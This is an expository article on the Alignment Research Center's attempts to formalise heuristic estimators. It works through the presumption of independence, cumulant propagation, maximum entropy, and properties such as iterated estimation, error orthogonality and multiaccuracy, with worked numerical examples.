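A random integer x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime, but the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N.

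But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, not a quarter as independence would suggest, so accounting for parity doubles the estimate. Other small primes lower it. For example, 3 divides one of the two numbers unless x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which happens only a third of the time.

| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither x nor x + 2 | Chance under independence | Ratio |
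|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 |

The product of the ratios is 1.5 after the prime 3 and 1.37 after the prime 7, and it approaches about 1.32 as more primes are included. The corrected estimate is therefore about 30 per cent higher than N/ln²N.

The corrected argument still uses the presumption, but at a finer level. It treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated once the remainders of x on division by small primes are given, as Tao's advanced heuristic recommends. It also treats divisibility by different primes as unrelated. The same method covers consecutive integers, for which the ratio for the prime 2 is 0. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters in the long run. The conjecture agrees with the data, but Christiano and colleagues expect a proof to be extremely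 difficult, so the estimate of 1.32 remains open to revision.

### Corrections that don't settle on a direction

Fermat's equation with exponent 4, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, has no solution in positive integers. If we treat "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as unrelated, the estimated probability that a solution exists is 2.8 per cent. Christiano and colleagues then revise it four times:

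- Checking by hand that no solution has a = 6 and b ≤ 6 lowers it to 2.3 per cent.
- Any solution in which a and b share a factor is a multiple of a smaller one, so the search can ignore such pairs, and the estimate falls to 1.4 per cent.
- Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range in which they could coincide, which raises it to 1.7 per cent.
- Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2 per cent.

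Each of these revisions is sound, but two of them move the estimate away from the truth. The relationship found by checking a = 6 is also peculiar, because it has no deeper cause. There happened to be no coincidence there, and the estimate had already given that outcome a probability of 99.5 per cent. Christiano and colleagues still count it as a technical failure of the presumption. If every such accident counts as a "reason to think that X and Y are related", then brute calculation can supply such reasons.

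The presumption of independence also gives the right answer in a case where a famous conjecture was wrong. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, while the independence estimate predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

To find out how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They advise against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged their own arguments without a formal standard. The figure also gives little evidence of how accurate the arguments are, because the problems are unsolved.

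### Applying the rule to everything

The informal condition is needed because an estimator with linearity and respect for proofs cannot always estimate a product by multiplying the estimates of its factors. Let b be a bit that the estimator puts at 1/2. Since b is 0 or 1, b² = b, and this has a one-line proof. Given that proof, linearity and respect for proofs force the estimate of b² to equal the estimate of b, which is 1/2. Multiplying the estimates, with b as both factors, gives 1/4 instead. The 2022 paper's simplest algorithm for arithmetic circuits makes the same error because it ignores all correlations. It estimates the average square of a standard normal variable as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true value is 1.

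An estimate can depend on which quantities we presume to be independent. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Y be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and suppose we want to estimate the average of (X + Y)(X − Y). If we presume that X and Y are independent, the four equally likely cases give 0, 1, −4 and −3, and the average is −1.5. If we instead presume that the factors X + Y and X − Y are independent, we multiply their averages, 1.5 and −0.5, and get −0.75.

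Here −1.5 is correct however X and Y are related, because the product expands to X² − Y² and the cross terms cancel. An argument that includes this expansion would settle which answer is correct. Without one, the same rule gives both answers, because it doesn't specify which pair of quantities to presume independent. If we presume that X and Y are independent, their sum and difference have a covariance of −0.75, so we can't also presume that the sum and difference are independent.

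The primes offer a less artificial case. An integer x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. It is also prime if no prime up to √x divides it, since a composite number always has a factor in that range. The two descriptions are equivalent, and in each we can treat divisibility by different primes as independent and multiply the probabilities 1 − 1/p. By a theorem of Mertens, the first product is close to 0.56/ln x and the second is close to 1.12/ln x. The true density, 1/ln x, lies between them. (Christiano and colleagues do get 1/ln x from the first description, but by solving for a density that is consistent with itself rather than by multiplying over the actual primes.)

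### A circuit with a shared input

Circuits seem to avoid the problem of which pair to use, because each gate has two definite inputs. The simplest algorithm in the 2022 paper gives every input bit probability 1/2, then works through the gates in order, treating each gate's two inputs as independent. Christiano and colleagues try it on a circuit with three input bits whose output is the XOR of two AND gates that share an input. (XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.)

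A circuit of this kind takes the XOR of

- A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)
- B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

The algorithm assigns probability 3/4 to each OR gate and 1/2 to the gate z₁ XOR z₃, so A and B each get 3/8. All of these are correct. For the output it calculates (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64. The circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64. The whole error comes from the last gate, because A and B are both 1 on a quarter of the inputs, and this fraction would be 9/64 if they were independent.

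Now suppose somebody points out the shared gate z₁ XOR z₃. When it is 0, A and B are both 0, so the output is 0. When it is 1, each of the two OR gates is 1 with probability 3/4, and if we presume that they are independent, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 3/8. The estimate becomes ½ × 3/8 = 12/64. This is below 16/64, but much closer to it than 30/64 was. Suppose somebody then points out that when the shared gate is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so the OR gates differ exactly when z₂ is 0. That happens half the time, so the estimate becomes ½ × ½ = 16/64, which is exact.

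Under the presumption, each argument is meant to replace a crude assumption with a milder one, as happened here. This was easy because the shared gate divided the inputs into cases. Often an argument supplies only some correlations and no such division, so the estimator needs a default for everything else.

### Three events and two defaults

Suppose we know only the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of three events and the probabilities p₁₂, p₁₃ and p₂₃ that each pair happens together, and we want to estimate the probability that all three happen. Estimating this as p₁p₂p₃ would ignore what we know about the pairs. Christiano and colleagues think that extending the presumption of independence coherently to such cases is probably the largest difficulty that separates formalising heuristic arguments from formalising proofs.

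Their own proposal uses joint cumulants, which isolate the part of an average that smaller groups of variables don't account for. The joint cumulant of one variable is its average, and that of two is their covariance. For three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

If one of the three variables is independent of the other two, κ is 0. The additive default is to guess that κ is 0 when only the variables' averages and covariances are known, and then solve the equation for E[XYZ]. Every term is linear in each variable separately, so the estimates satisfy linearity.

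However, they can be negative. Let the events be mutually exclusive, each with probability 1/3, like three equally likely outcomes of a single draw. Then X, Y and Z are bits that record which event happened, every covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9, and the estimate for all three happening is

1/27 + 3 × (−1/9) × (1/3) = −2/27.

The true probability is 0, and the proof takes one line, since no two of the events can happen together.

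Another natural default is multiplicative. It starts from p₁p₂p₃ and multiplies by a ratio for each pair, p₁₂/(p₁p₂) and so on, much as the corrections for twin primes did. The result simplifies to

p₁₂ · p₁₃ · p₂₃ / (p₁ · p₂ · p₃).

Physicists have long used this formula, called Kirkwood's superposition approximation, for groups of three particles in a liquid. It is never negative, and it correctly gives 0 for the mutually exclusive events.

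The multiplicative default isn't linear. Let x, y and z be bits that are each 1 with probability 1/2, and let each pair be 1 together with probability 3/8. The default estimates xyz as (3/8)³ / (1/2)³ = 27/64. For (1 − x)yz, the pair probabilities are 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, so the estimate is 3/64. The two products add up to yz, whose probability is 3/8, or 24/64. Linearity would require the two estimates to add up to 24/64 as well, but they add up to 30/64.

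| Estimate, in 64ths | Additive | Multiplicative | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | 20 | 27 | 16 to 24 |
| (1 − x)yz | 4 | 3 | 0 to 8 |
| Sum | 24 | 30 | 24 |

The multiplicative default also breaks a proved bound here, because the three bits can't all be 1 more often than y and z are both 1. Respecting proofs therefore requires more than keeping estimates above 0.

Christiano and colleagues use a multiplicative default themselves in another example. They want to estimate the total weight of all routes through a network that visit every point once, where a route's weight is the product of its links' weights. They have one estimate based on the links that leave each point, another based on the links that arrive, and a naive one based on the average link. Presuming that the two kinds of information are independent, they multiply the first two estimates and divide by the naive one.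 (The printed formula has an extra factor, evidently a slip.) This works if all the weights are positive. If some are negative, they have to estimate the totals for positive and negative routes separately and subtract, and the error can be very large when the two totals nearly cancel.

Even with positive weights, the combined estimate was sometimes worse than the naive one, particularly when a few links had most of the weight. The combined estimate is based on drawing links at random, and a draw that picks the same link twice violates both conditions, so the conditions were correlated. Presuming independence only among draws without repeats corrected this, and the new estimate was typically much better than either of the original two.

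### The most spread-out distribution

For three events, a different default avoids the conflict. Among all the joint distributions that match the known probabilities, it picks the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread out. Its estimates are averages over a genuine distribution, so they are linear and obey every bound. It gives 0 for the mutually exclusive events and 20/64 for xyz in the table, where it happens to agree with the additive default.

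The difficulty is that the computation grows exponentially, since n events have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Neyman's impossibility theorem rules out an efficient version for circuits in general, unless P = PP.

Maximum entropy can also change an estimate in response to irrelevant information. If all we know is that x is a bit, it assigns probability 1/2 to x = 1. If we then introduce a second bit w that can be 1 only when x is 1, there are three possible combinations, each with probability 1/3. The probability that x = 1 rises to 2/3, although we have learned nothing that bears on x. Neyman's centroid estimate changed for a similar reason.

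### The estimator that Christiano and colleagues built

Cumulant propagation, the estimator in the 2022 paper, is based on the additive default. Its arguments specify which joint cumulants to track through a circuit, and it sets all the others to 0. Christiano and colleagues report that it satisfies every property on their list except respect for proofs. Jenner (2022), who had no part in the work, also pointed out its pathological behaviour in *ARC paper*, a summary for an online forum.

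The trouble can start with pairs, if the estimator tracks only some of them. Let X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and suppose it knows that Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but has not tracked Cov(X, Z). It sets the missing covariance to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 0 = −1.2.

The estimator can return a negative average for a square, which is impossible. Christiano and colleagues believe this failure is closely connected to the estimator's returning probabilities below 0 or above 1 for circuits on bits.

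They reject replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0, because the simple version breaks linearity and because doing so amounts to assuming that everything the estimator left out exactly cancels what it tracked. They object equally to ignoring the known covariances, which are good evidence. An estimator that started discarding such evidence might end up discarding nearly all of it.

In this example, maximum entropy gives a sensible repair by filling in the missing covariance as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. This takes polynomial time when the missing information concerns pairs. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown, and in some cases no maximum-entropy distribution exists. They conjecture that an estimator without these faults probably exists. The negative estimates were observed in one particular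 algorithm.

### Is the presumption coherent?

Ordinary conditional probability seems to avoid these problems. We could model the unknown quantities as independent random variables and condition on any relationships we prove between them. Conditional expectations are linear and respect proofs. They also handle a bit multiplied by itself correctly, since both factors are the same random bit.

One objection to conditioning is that it changes more than it should. Suppose three independent events each have probability 1/3, and we condition on no two of them happening together. The remaining cases are that none happens, with original probability 8/27, and that exactly one does, with original probability 4/27 for each event. After conditioning, each event has probability 4/20, or 1/5. Learning how the events relate has changed our estimate for each one, even if we had good grounds for 1/3. We could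 insist on keeping 1/3, but then we are choosing among the distributions that fit, which was the original problem.

The proposal also requires a starting distribution for every quantity, and choosing it is a large part of what an estimator must do. Conditioning takes a lot of computation, because for a complicated logical formula it can require something close to counting the formula's solutions.

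The presumption may also sometimes fail even when no relationship has been overlooked, contrary to ARC's assumption that there is always an explanation to find. The comments under *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a forum post, discuss a possible exception, a heuristic about whether a large number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. One commenter found this type of failure especially interesting because the argument seemed to be wrong "instead of merely overlooking something". Someone replied that the problem was the use of a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of many rare independent events, because the number of prime factors follows a normal distribution for large numbers, but then retracted the point, since both approximations are too coarse to distinguish even from odd.

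The independent model treats the number of prime factors of n as a Poisson count with average λ ≈ ln ln n. Such a count is even more often than odd, by a margin of e^(−2λ), or about 1/(ln n)². The real margin shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/ln n, so the model's estimate is too large for large n. The model leaves out the fact that the prime factors of n, counted with repeats, must multiply to exactly n. But noticing this does not immediately give a better estimate of the margin, so it is unclear whether it is the missing argument or only a sign that one exists.

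## Iterated estimation and error orthogonality

Linearity and respect for proofs allow too many estimators, and the presumption of independence depends on a condition that nobody has made exact. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues looked for another property that they could state precisely, starting from the informal idea that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They call this idea the principle of unpredictable errors.

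Suppose G estimates Y at 90 from the arguments in Π, and estimates from the same arguments that 90 is 3 too low. Then it should have returned 93. The simplest formal version of the principle rules out such cases by requiring that G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0 for every expression Y and every set of arguments Π. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are stronger versions, modelled on two laws of conditional expectation.

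### How a Bayesian reasoner revises estimates

A Bayesian reasoner revises probabilities by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If they expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate of some quantity, they would already have raised it today. They therefore satisfy the martingale property, meaning that their present estimate equals their expected future estimate.

The property concerns averages, so an estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 90 per cent and will find out tomorrow whether it happened. The estimate has a 90 per cent chance of rising by 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of falling by 90 points, so the expected change is zero.

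The law of iterated expectations is the general statement. If H′ is some information about the world and H is more detailed information that includes H′, then

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

For example, suppose the twenty digits in the earlier example were truly random, each independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Let Y be their sum, let H be the value D of the first digit, and let H′ contain no information. Someone who knows D expects a sum of D + 85.5, because the other nineteen digits average 4.5 each. Without knowing D, the expected value of D + 85.5 is 90, which is also the expected sum.

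The second law, which Christiano and colleagues call the projection law, is stronger. For any two quantities X and Y with finite mean squares,

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

The first factor is the error that someone with information H makes in estimating Y, and the second is the same person's estimate of X. Given H, the second factor is a known number and the error averages 0, so their product averages 0. This is true whatever H contains, so the product also averages 0 for someone who knows only H′. If X is the constant 1, the second factor is 1 and the equation reduces to the law of iterated expectations.

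The term "orthogonality" comes from geometry. If we call two quantities perpendicular when their average product is zero, then E[Y | H] is the perpendicular projection of Y onto the set of quantities that H determines. The error, Y − E[Y | H], is therefore perpendicular to every quantity in that set.

The projection law rules out some mistakes that the weaker law allows. Suppose someone overreacts to the first digit, D, and estimates the sum at 2D + 81. For D = 5 that gives 91 instead of 90.5, and for D = 9 it gives 99 instead of 94.5. These estimates have the correct average, 90, but they are too high whenever D is above 4.5 and too low whenever D is below it, so anyone who sees D can predict the direction of the error. This violates the projection law, because the average of the error times D is −8.25 instead of 0.

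### Iterated estimation

A heuristic estimator has iterated estimation if, for every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ ⊆ Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G uses the larger set of arguments, Π. The outer G estimates the inner G's output using only Π′. The equation requires this estimate to equal G's estimate of Y from Π′.

In the digit example, let Π contain π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂, the proofs that the first two digits are 5 and 4, and let Π′ contain only π₁₀₁. Given π₁₀₁, the estimate of Y is 90.5. Iterated estimation requires G, given π₁₀₁, to also estimate G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) as 90.5. Its actual value is 90, but π₁₀₁ alone gives no reason to estimate the second digit as less than 4.5.

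The inputs to G are mathematical expressions, so the equation requires G(Y | Π) to count as one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, which gave an earlier, informal version of the property for circuits, points out that G(C | Π, Π′) isn't quite a Boolean circuit. It solves this by letting G accept any computer program that outputs a real number. G(Y | Π) is then a program with no inputs that runs G on Y and Π and outputs the result. Neyman sees no fundamental obstacle to this extension, but his algorithm G_lin works only on circuits, so nobody can test G_lin against the property as it stands.

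The other oddity is that G is supposed to be efficient, so the outer G could run the inner program, find that it returns 90, and answer 90. But iterated estimation requires the outer G to ignore π₁₀₂, even though its text appears in the expression. Neyman raises this as a reason to doubt that an estimator should imitate iterated expectations at all, but answers that G should ignore π₁₀₂ anyway because it isn't meant to do calculations of its own. Christiano and colleagues add that processing and merging arguments is difficult in general, so G shouldn't try to guess how further arguments would change its estimate.

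Somebody could still supply a record of the inner program's run as a further argument ρ. Since ρ proves that G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 90, respect for proofs would make G's estimate of that expression 90. This causes no contradiction, because iterated estimation does not apply when {π₁₀₁, ρ} is not a subset of {π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂}. A Bayesian who learned that they would estimate 90 after seeing more evidence would move to 90 at once. Iterated estimation, as defined, does not require G to change its estimate of Y in this way.

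### Error orthogonality

Error orthogonality requires that, for all expressions X and Y and all sets of arguments with Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The estimates here use three sets of arguments. The estimate of Y, whose error is the first factor, uses Π. The estimate of X uses Π₁. The outer G uses Π₂ to estimate the product of the two factors.

Christiano and colleagues read the left-hand side as a subjective covariance. For quantities A and B, G(AB | Π₂) − G(A | Π₂) · G(B | Π₂) measures how much someone who knows only Π₂ expects A and B to rise and fall together. If A is the error in the estimate of Y, then G(A | Π₂) = 0 by linearity and iterated estimation, so only G(AB | Π₂) is left.

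An estimator can overreact in the same way as the forecaster. Suppose that G, on receiving the proof that the first digit is 5, raises its estimate of each of the other nineteen digits from 4.5 to about 4.526, so that its estimate of the sum becomes 91. It adjusts correspondingly for any other first digit. Its estimate of the sum is still the sum of its estimates, and none of them contradicts a proof. If G treats the digits as independent and uniform when it has no arguments, its estimate of its own future answer is 90, as iterated estimation requires. But with X as the first digit, Π = Π₁ = {π₁₀₁} and Π₂ empty, the left-hand side of the orthogonality equation is −8.25 rather than 0.

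It looks as if error orthogonality must include iterated estimation, since the projection law includes the law of iterated expectations when X = 1. For G this does not follow. Putting X = 1 gives

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

G(1 | Π₁) equals 1 if G estimates constants correctly. But the input to the outer G contains a program that returns 1 rather than the numeral 1, and G need not treat the two alike. Linearity lets a constant move outside G only when the constant is written out as a number, which is also why G could get (1 + 1) · (1 + 1) wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore need an additional assumption, for instance that G(Z · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = G(Z | Π₂) for every expression Z. With that and linearity, error orthogonality implies iterated estimation. Running the program easily proves that G(1 | Π₁) = 1, but the definition has to hold even for sets Π₂ that contain no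 such proof.

### Four cases with the digits

Christiano and colleagues illustrate error orthogonality with Y as the sum of the twenty digits and X as the first digit alone. Each of the sets Π, Π₁ and Π₂ is either empty or contains only π₁₀₁, the proof that X = 5. The table gives the outer G's estimate of the product in four cases. In the last two, one of the conditions in the definition fails.

| Π | Π₁ | Π₂ | Condition that fails | Estimate of the product |
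|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | empty | none | 0 |
| empty | empty | π₁₀₁ | Π₂ ⊆ Π | 2.25 |
| empty | π₁₀₁ | empty | Π₁ ⊆ Π | 8.25 |

When all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the outer G is given the proof that X = 5, so it estimates G(X | Π₁) at 5. It estimates both Y and G(Y | Π) at 90.5, so their estimated difference is 0 and the product is 5 × 0 = 0.

If we take π₁₀₁ away from the outer G only, it no longer has a definite value for G(X | Π₁), which could be any digit d. Whatever d turns out to be, though, the inner estimate of Y will be d + 85.5, and that is also the best guess for Y given d. The expected error is 0 for each of the ten possible digits, so the estimate of the product is 0. (The actual value of the product is nowhere near 0. Since Y is 78, it is (78 − 90.5) × 5 = −62.5. Error orthogonality constrains what G estimates from limited information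 and does not require its errors to be small.)

In the third case, only the outer G is given π₁₀₁. It estimates Y as 90.5, while the inner estimates, made without arguments, are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. The product is (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. This isn't a flaw in G, because someone who has seen the first digit can predict something about the error of someone who hasn't.

The last case gives π₁₀₁ only to the estimate of X. The estimate of Y is then 90 whatever the first digit is, but the true sum tends to be larger when the first digit is larger. Christiano and colleagues say only that the estimate of the product is positive. If the digits are uniform and independent, the expected error for a first digit d is d − 4.5, so the product is d(d − 4.5) on average. Over the ten possible values of d, d² averages 28.5 and 4.5d averages 20.25, so the product averages 8.25. The obvious correction is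 to add d − 4.5 to the estimate of 90, which gives d + 85.5, the estimate G makes once it has π₁₀₁.

### The argument for the properties

The case for error orthogonality rests on the comparison between G and a reasonable observer. It has four steps:

1. G(Y | Π) is the estimate that a reasonable observer would make who knew exactly what is in Π.
2. If the left-hand side is not 0, an observer who knows only Π₂ expects the estimate G(X | Π₁) to help predict the error in G(Y | Π).
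3. An observer who knows Π knows everything in Π₁ and Π₂, and so can work out G(X | Π₁) and make the same prediction.
4. A reasonable observer would use that prediction to correct the estimate of Y before giving it.

G(Y | Π) should then already have no predictable error, so the left-hand side should be 0. The argument for iterated estimation is the same, except that the observer predicts the error without a second estimate. The third step is also the reason for the conditions Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π, since without them the observer with Π might lack something needed for the prediction.

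The third step is the hardest for an actual algorithm. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows every consequence of what they know, but G is an efficient program, and the property must hold for every expression X and every subset Π₁. Thirty arguments already have about a billion subsets, so G could not check them one at a time for predictable errors. The property would have to follow from how G combines its arguments. Christiano and colleagues came to see the principle as a requirement that G account for the information in each argument when merging them.

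A nonzero value shows only that G's estimates are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. The estimate of Y may have a predictable error, or the outer G may incorrectly predict one. In the Alignment Research Center's terms, both properties are primarily soundness conditions. They require the estimates to be consistent with one another but do not require G to make good use of an argument.

An estimator that returns 0 for every expression satisfies both equations, since every term in them is 0. It is also linear, and it respects proofs in the literal sense, because its estimate of a quantity proved nonnegative is never below 0. Of the properties with exact definitions, only the requirement on constants excludes it.

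### Satisfying the equations by special-casing

Christiano and colleagues have two objections to their own properties, both of which arise because the properties concern G's estimates of its own output. One is that G could satisfy them with a special rule. When asked to estimate an expression of the form G(Y | Π) given a subset Π′ of the arguments in Π, G could calculate and return G(Y | Π′). This would satisfy iterated estimation for every Y, Π and Π′, even if G's other estimates were bad.

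Proof verifiers offer a parallel. Let V be a verifier that returns 1 if π proves the statement x and 0 otherwise. The statement s(x, π), "if V(x, π) = 1, then x", always has a proof. If V accepts π, then π proves x, and therefore s. If V rejects π, the record of its run proves that V(x, π) is not 1, so s is true because its condition is false.

Someone could therefore build V to accept s(x, π) without reading its proof, and this would never make V accept a false statement. We still wouldn't want V to work like this, because it should check a proof of s(x, π) as it checks any other. In the same way, G should satisfy iterated estimation because of how it handles arguments in general. A check for one type of expression would also be easy to evade. For example, a check that looks for G's own code would not recognise a copy of G in another programming language, even though the copy returns the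 same numbers.

The trick may not work for an estimator that must also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality meaningfully constrain such estimators, or whether a trivial modification of any of them would satisfy all four properties.

Linearity looks like the smaller obstacle, because a patched estimator could handle a sum one term at a time. Respect for proofs could cause more trouble. The patch returns G(Y | Π′), which may differ from the actual output of G(Y | Π). If Π′ contained a proof of that output, respect for proofs would require the estimator to return the proved value, but the patch would return G(Y | Π′) instead. Since Π′ is a subset of Π, such a proof would have to be about G's output on a set that includes the proof itself. The proof can't be a complete record of the run, because G reads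 its arguments, so the record would have to include the reading of itself and be longer than itself. This argument doesn't rule out a shorter proof from general facts about how G behaves.

### Nothing about simple inputs

The other objection is that the properties are hard to use. Someone looking for a good estimator wants conditions that determine its answers in simple cases. Linearity and correct constants do this to some extent, since they fix the estimate of 2 · 2 at 4. Respect for proofs does too, and applying it to an AND gate showed why some estimates must fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

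Iterated estimation never gives an estimate for a particular circuit. Even in the simplest case, where Y = 1 and both sets of arguments are empty, it gives G(G(1 | ∅) | ∅) = 1, and the expression on the left contains the whole program G. Every instance of error orthogonality also contains G. Until someone writes G, we don't know what these expressions are, so each equation is a condition on how an unknown program responds to its own unknown code. This makes it hard to prove that the two properties conflict with linearity or respect for proofs, because the conflict that Neyman proved for estimates between 0 and 1 relies on estimates for particular circuits.

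For both reasons, Christiano and colleagues looked for versions of the principle that don't nest one G inside another. Their substitute, accuracy, replaces the outer G with an average over a stated distribution of expressions.

### Pulling out known factors

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* proposes another property based on conditional expectations. If the information H determines X, then E[XY | H] = X · E[Y | H], because X is a known number and can move outside the average. The version for estimators is called pulling out known factors. In the form that Christiano and colleagues give it, for all X and Y and all Π′ ⊆ Π,

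G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

This time the outer G has the larger set of arguments, which includes everything in Π′, so it should treat its own estimate from Π′ as a known number. For example, suppose X is the first digit, Π′ = {π₁₀₁} and Π = {π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂}. The estimate of X is 5 and the estimate of Y is 90, so G should estimate the product G(X | π₁₀₁) · Y at 450.

Together with iterated estimation, this property puts an odd requirement on G. If Y is the constant 1, linearity and correct constants reduce the property to G(G(X | Π′) | Π) = G(X | Π′), so G must estimate exactly its own output on any subset of its current arguments. But when the inner G has more arguments than the outer one, the outer G must not use the inner G's exact output. The table shows this for an outer G that has only π₁₀₁ and an inner G that estimates the sum of the twenty digits.

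| Arguments of the inner G | What the inner G returns | What the outer G must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 90 |
| π₁₀₁ | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂ | 90 | 90.5 |

In ordinary probability, this rule and the law of iterated expectations give a short proof of the projection law. The corresponding proof for G breaks down at the last step. Let W be the product in the definition of error orthogonality, (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁). Pulling out the second factor gives

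G(W | Π) = G(X | Π₁) · G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π),

and the last factor is 0 by linearity and iterated estimation. So G(W | Π) = 0. Iterated estimation also gives G(W | Π₂) = G(G(W | Π) | Π₂). In probability theory the proof would now be complete, because the expected value of 0 is 0. But the outer G on the right has only Π₂, and what it has to estimate is a program that returns 0, not the numeral 0. None of the properties says that it must get this right, just as none guaranteed that it would treat G(1 | Π₁) as 1.

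Christiano and colleagues expect pulling out known factors to have the same problems as the other two properties. G could satisfy it by looking for products that contain its own output, and every instance of the property contains G's code.

### Logical inductors and self-trust

Logical induction is a precedent for getting such properties without special-casing. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by track record and treats those probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the statement's probability on that day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) calls a market a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit it. Exploiting a market roughly means making unlimited profits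 while risking only a limited loss.

They list twelve desirable features of reasoning about mathematics, including self-trust, the expectation that one's later beliefs will be more accurate than one's present ones. The definition requires only two of the twelve, that a computer can calculate the prices and that traders can't exploit them, and the other ten follow from it.

The self-trust theorems in *Logical Induction* (2016) resemble the properties above. One is roughly that a logical inductor's expectation of a quantity on day n equals what it expects, on day n, its expectation to be on some later day. This corresponds to iterated estimation. Another extends this to a quantity multiplied by a feature of the later day's prices, and so resembles error orthogonality. Both follow from the requirement that traders cannot exploit the inductor. If it kept pricing things below the prices it expected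 to set later, a trader could repeatedly profit from the gap.

These guarantees would not be enough for G. They hold in the limit, as the number of days grows, and allow predictable errors on any given day. A logical inductor's later beliefs come from more days of computation, whereas G's estimates come from a chosen set of arguments. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove only that a computable logical inductor exists for any source of proofs, but G must be efficient.

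Christiano and colleagues were still looking for a formal property of G itself that, together with linearity and respect for proofs, only reasonable estimators could satisfy. They thought one plausibly exists but had none to propose. When the paper appeared in October 2024, the Alignment Research Center had spent most of that year on a different approach, activation modelling, which tries to learn the statistical properties of a neural network's internal values.

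## Accuracy over a distribution of expressions

Iterated estimation and error orthogonality both depend on G's estimates of its own errors, so every instance of them contains G's code. Christiano and colleagues also tried a version of the principle that doesn't use those estimates. They choose a probability distribution D over expressions and require the differences between G's estimates and the true values to average zero over D, either on their own or after being multiplied by some other quantity. They call properties of this kind accuracy.

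In the digit example, the expressions could be sums of the sixth decimals of the square roots of twenty integers, and D could be a rule for drawing the integers at random. Suppose the digits are uniform and independent under D. An estimator that returns 90 for every sum then has an average error of zero, so it passes the plain test. If we multiply each error by the first of the twenty digits, the average is 8.25, as in the earlier calculation for error orthogonality, so the estimator fails the test that uses the first digit.

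### The definitions

An estimator f here is any function that assigns a number to each expression Y in the family. A predictor X is a function of the same type, usually one that is easy to compute. The estimator f is X-accurate over D if

E_D[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E_D is the average over expressions drawn from D, and Y inside the brackets is the expression's true value. (The definition assumes that X and Y have finite mean squares.) If S is a set of predictors, f is S-multiaccurate if it is X-accurate for every X in S. It is self-accurate if it is X-accurate when X is f itself.

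When X is the constant 1, the condition is that f has the right average over D. If X is 1 for expressions with some feature and 0 for the rest, f must have the right average among the expressions with that feature.

Conditions like this come from research on fairness in machine learning. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea, and *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) developed it into a method for correcting existing predictors. The second paper's motivating case was a study of three commercial face recognition systems, which showed that a system can be accurate overall and still make systematic errors on an easily identified group. All three were roughly 90 per cent accurate at identifying gender on a popular benchmark, but accuracy for darker-skinned women and for lighter-skinned men differed by as much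 as 34 per cent.

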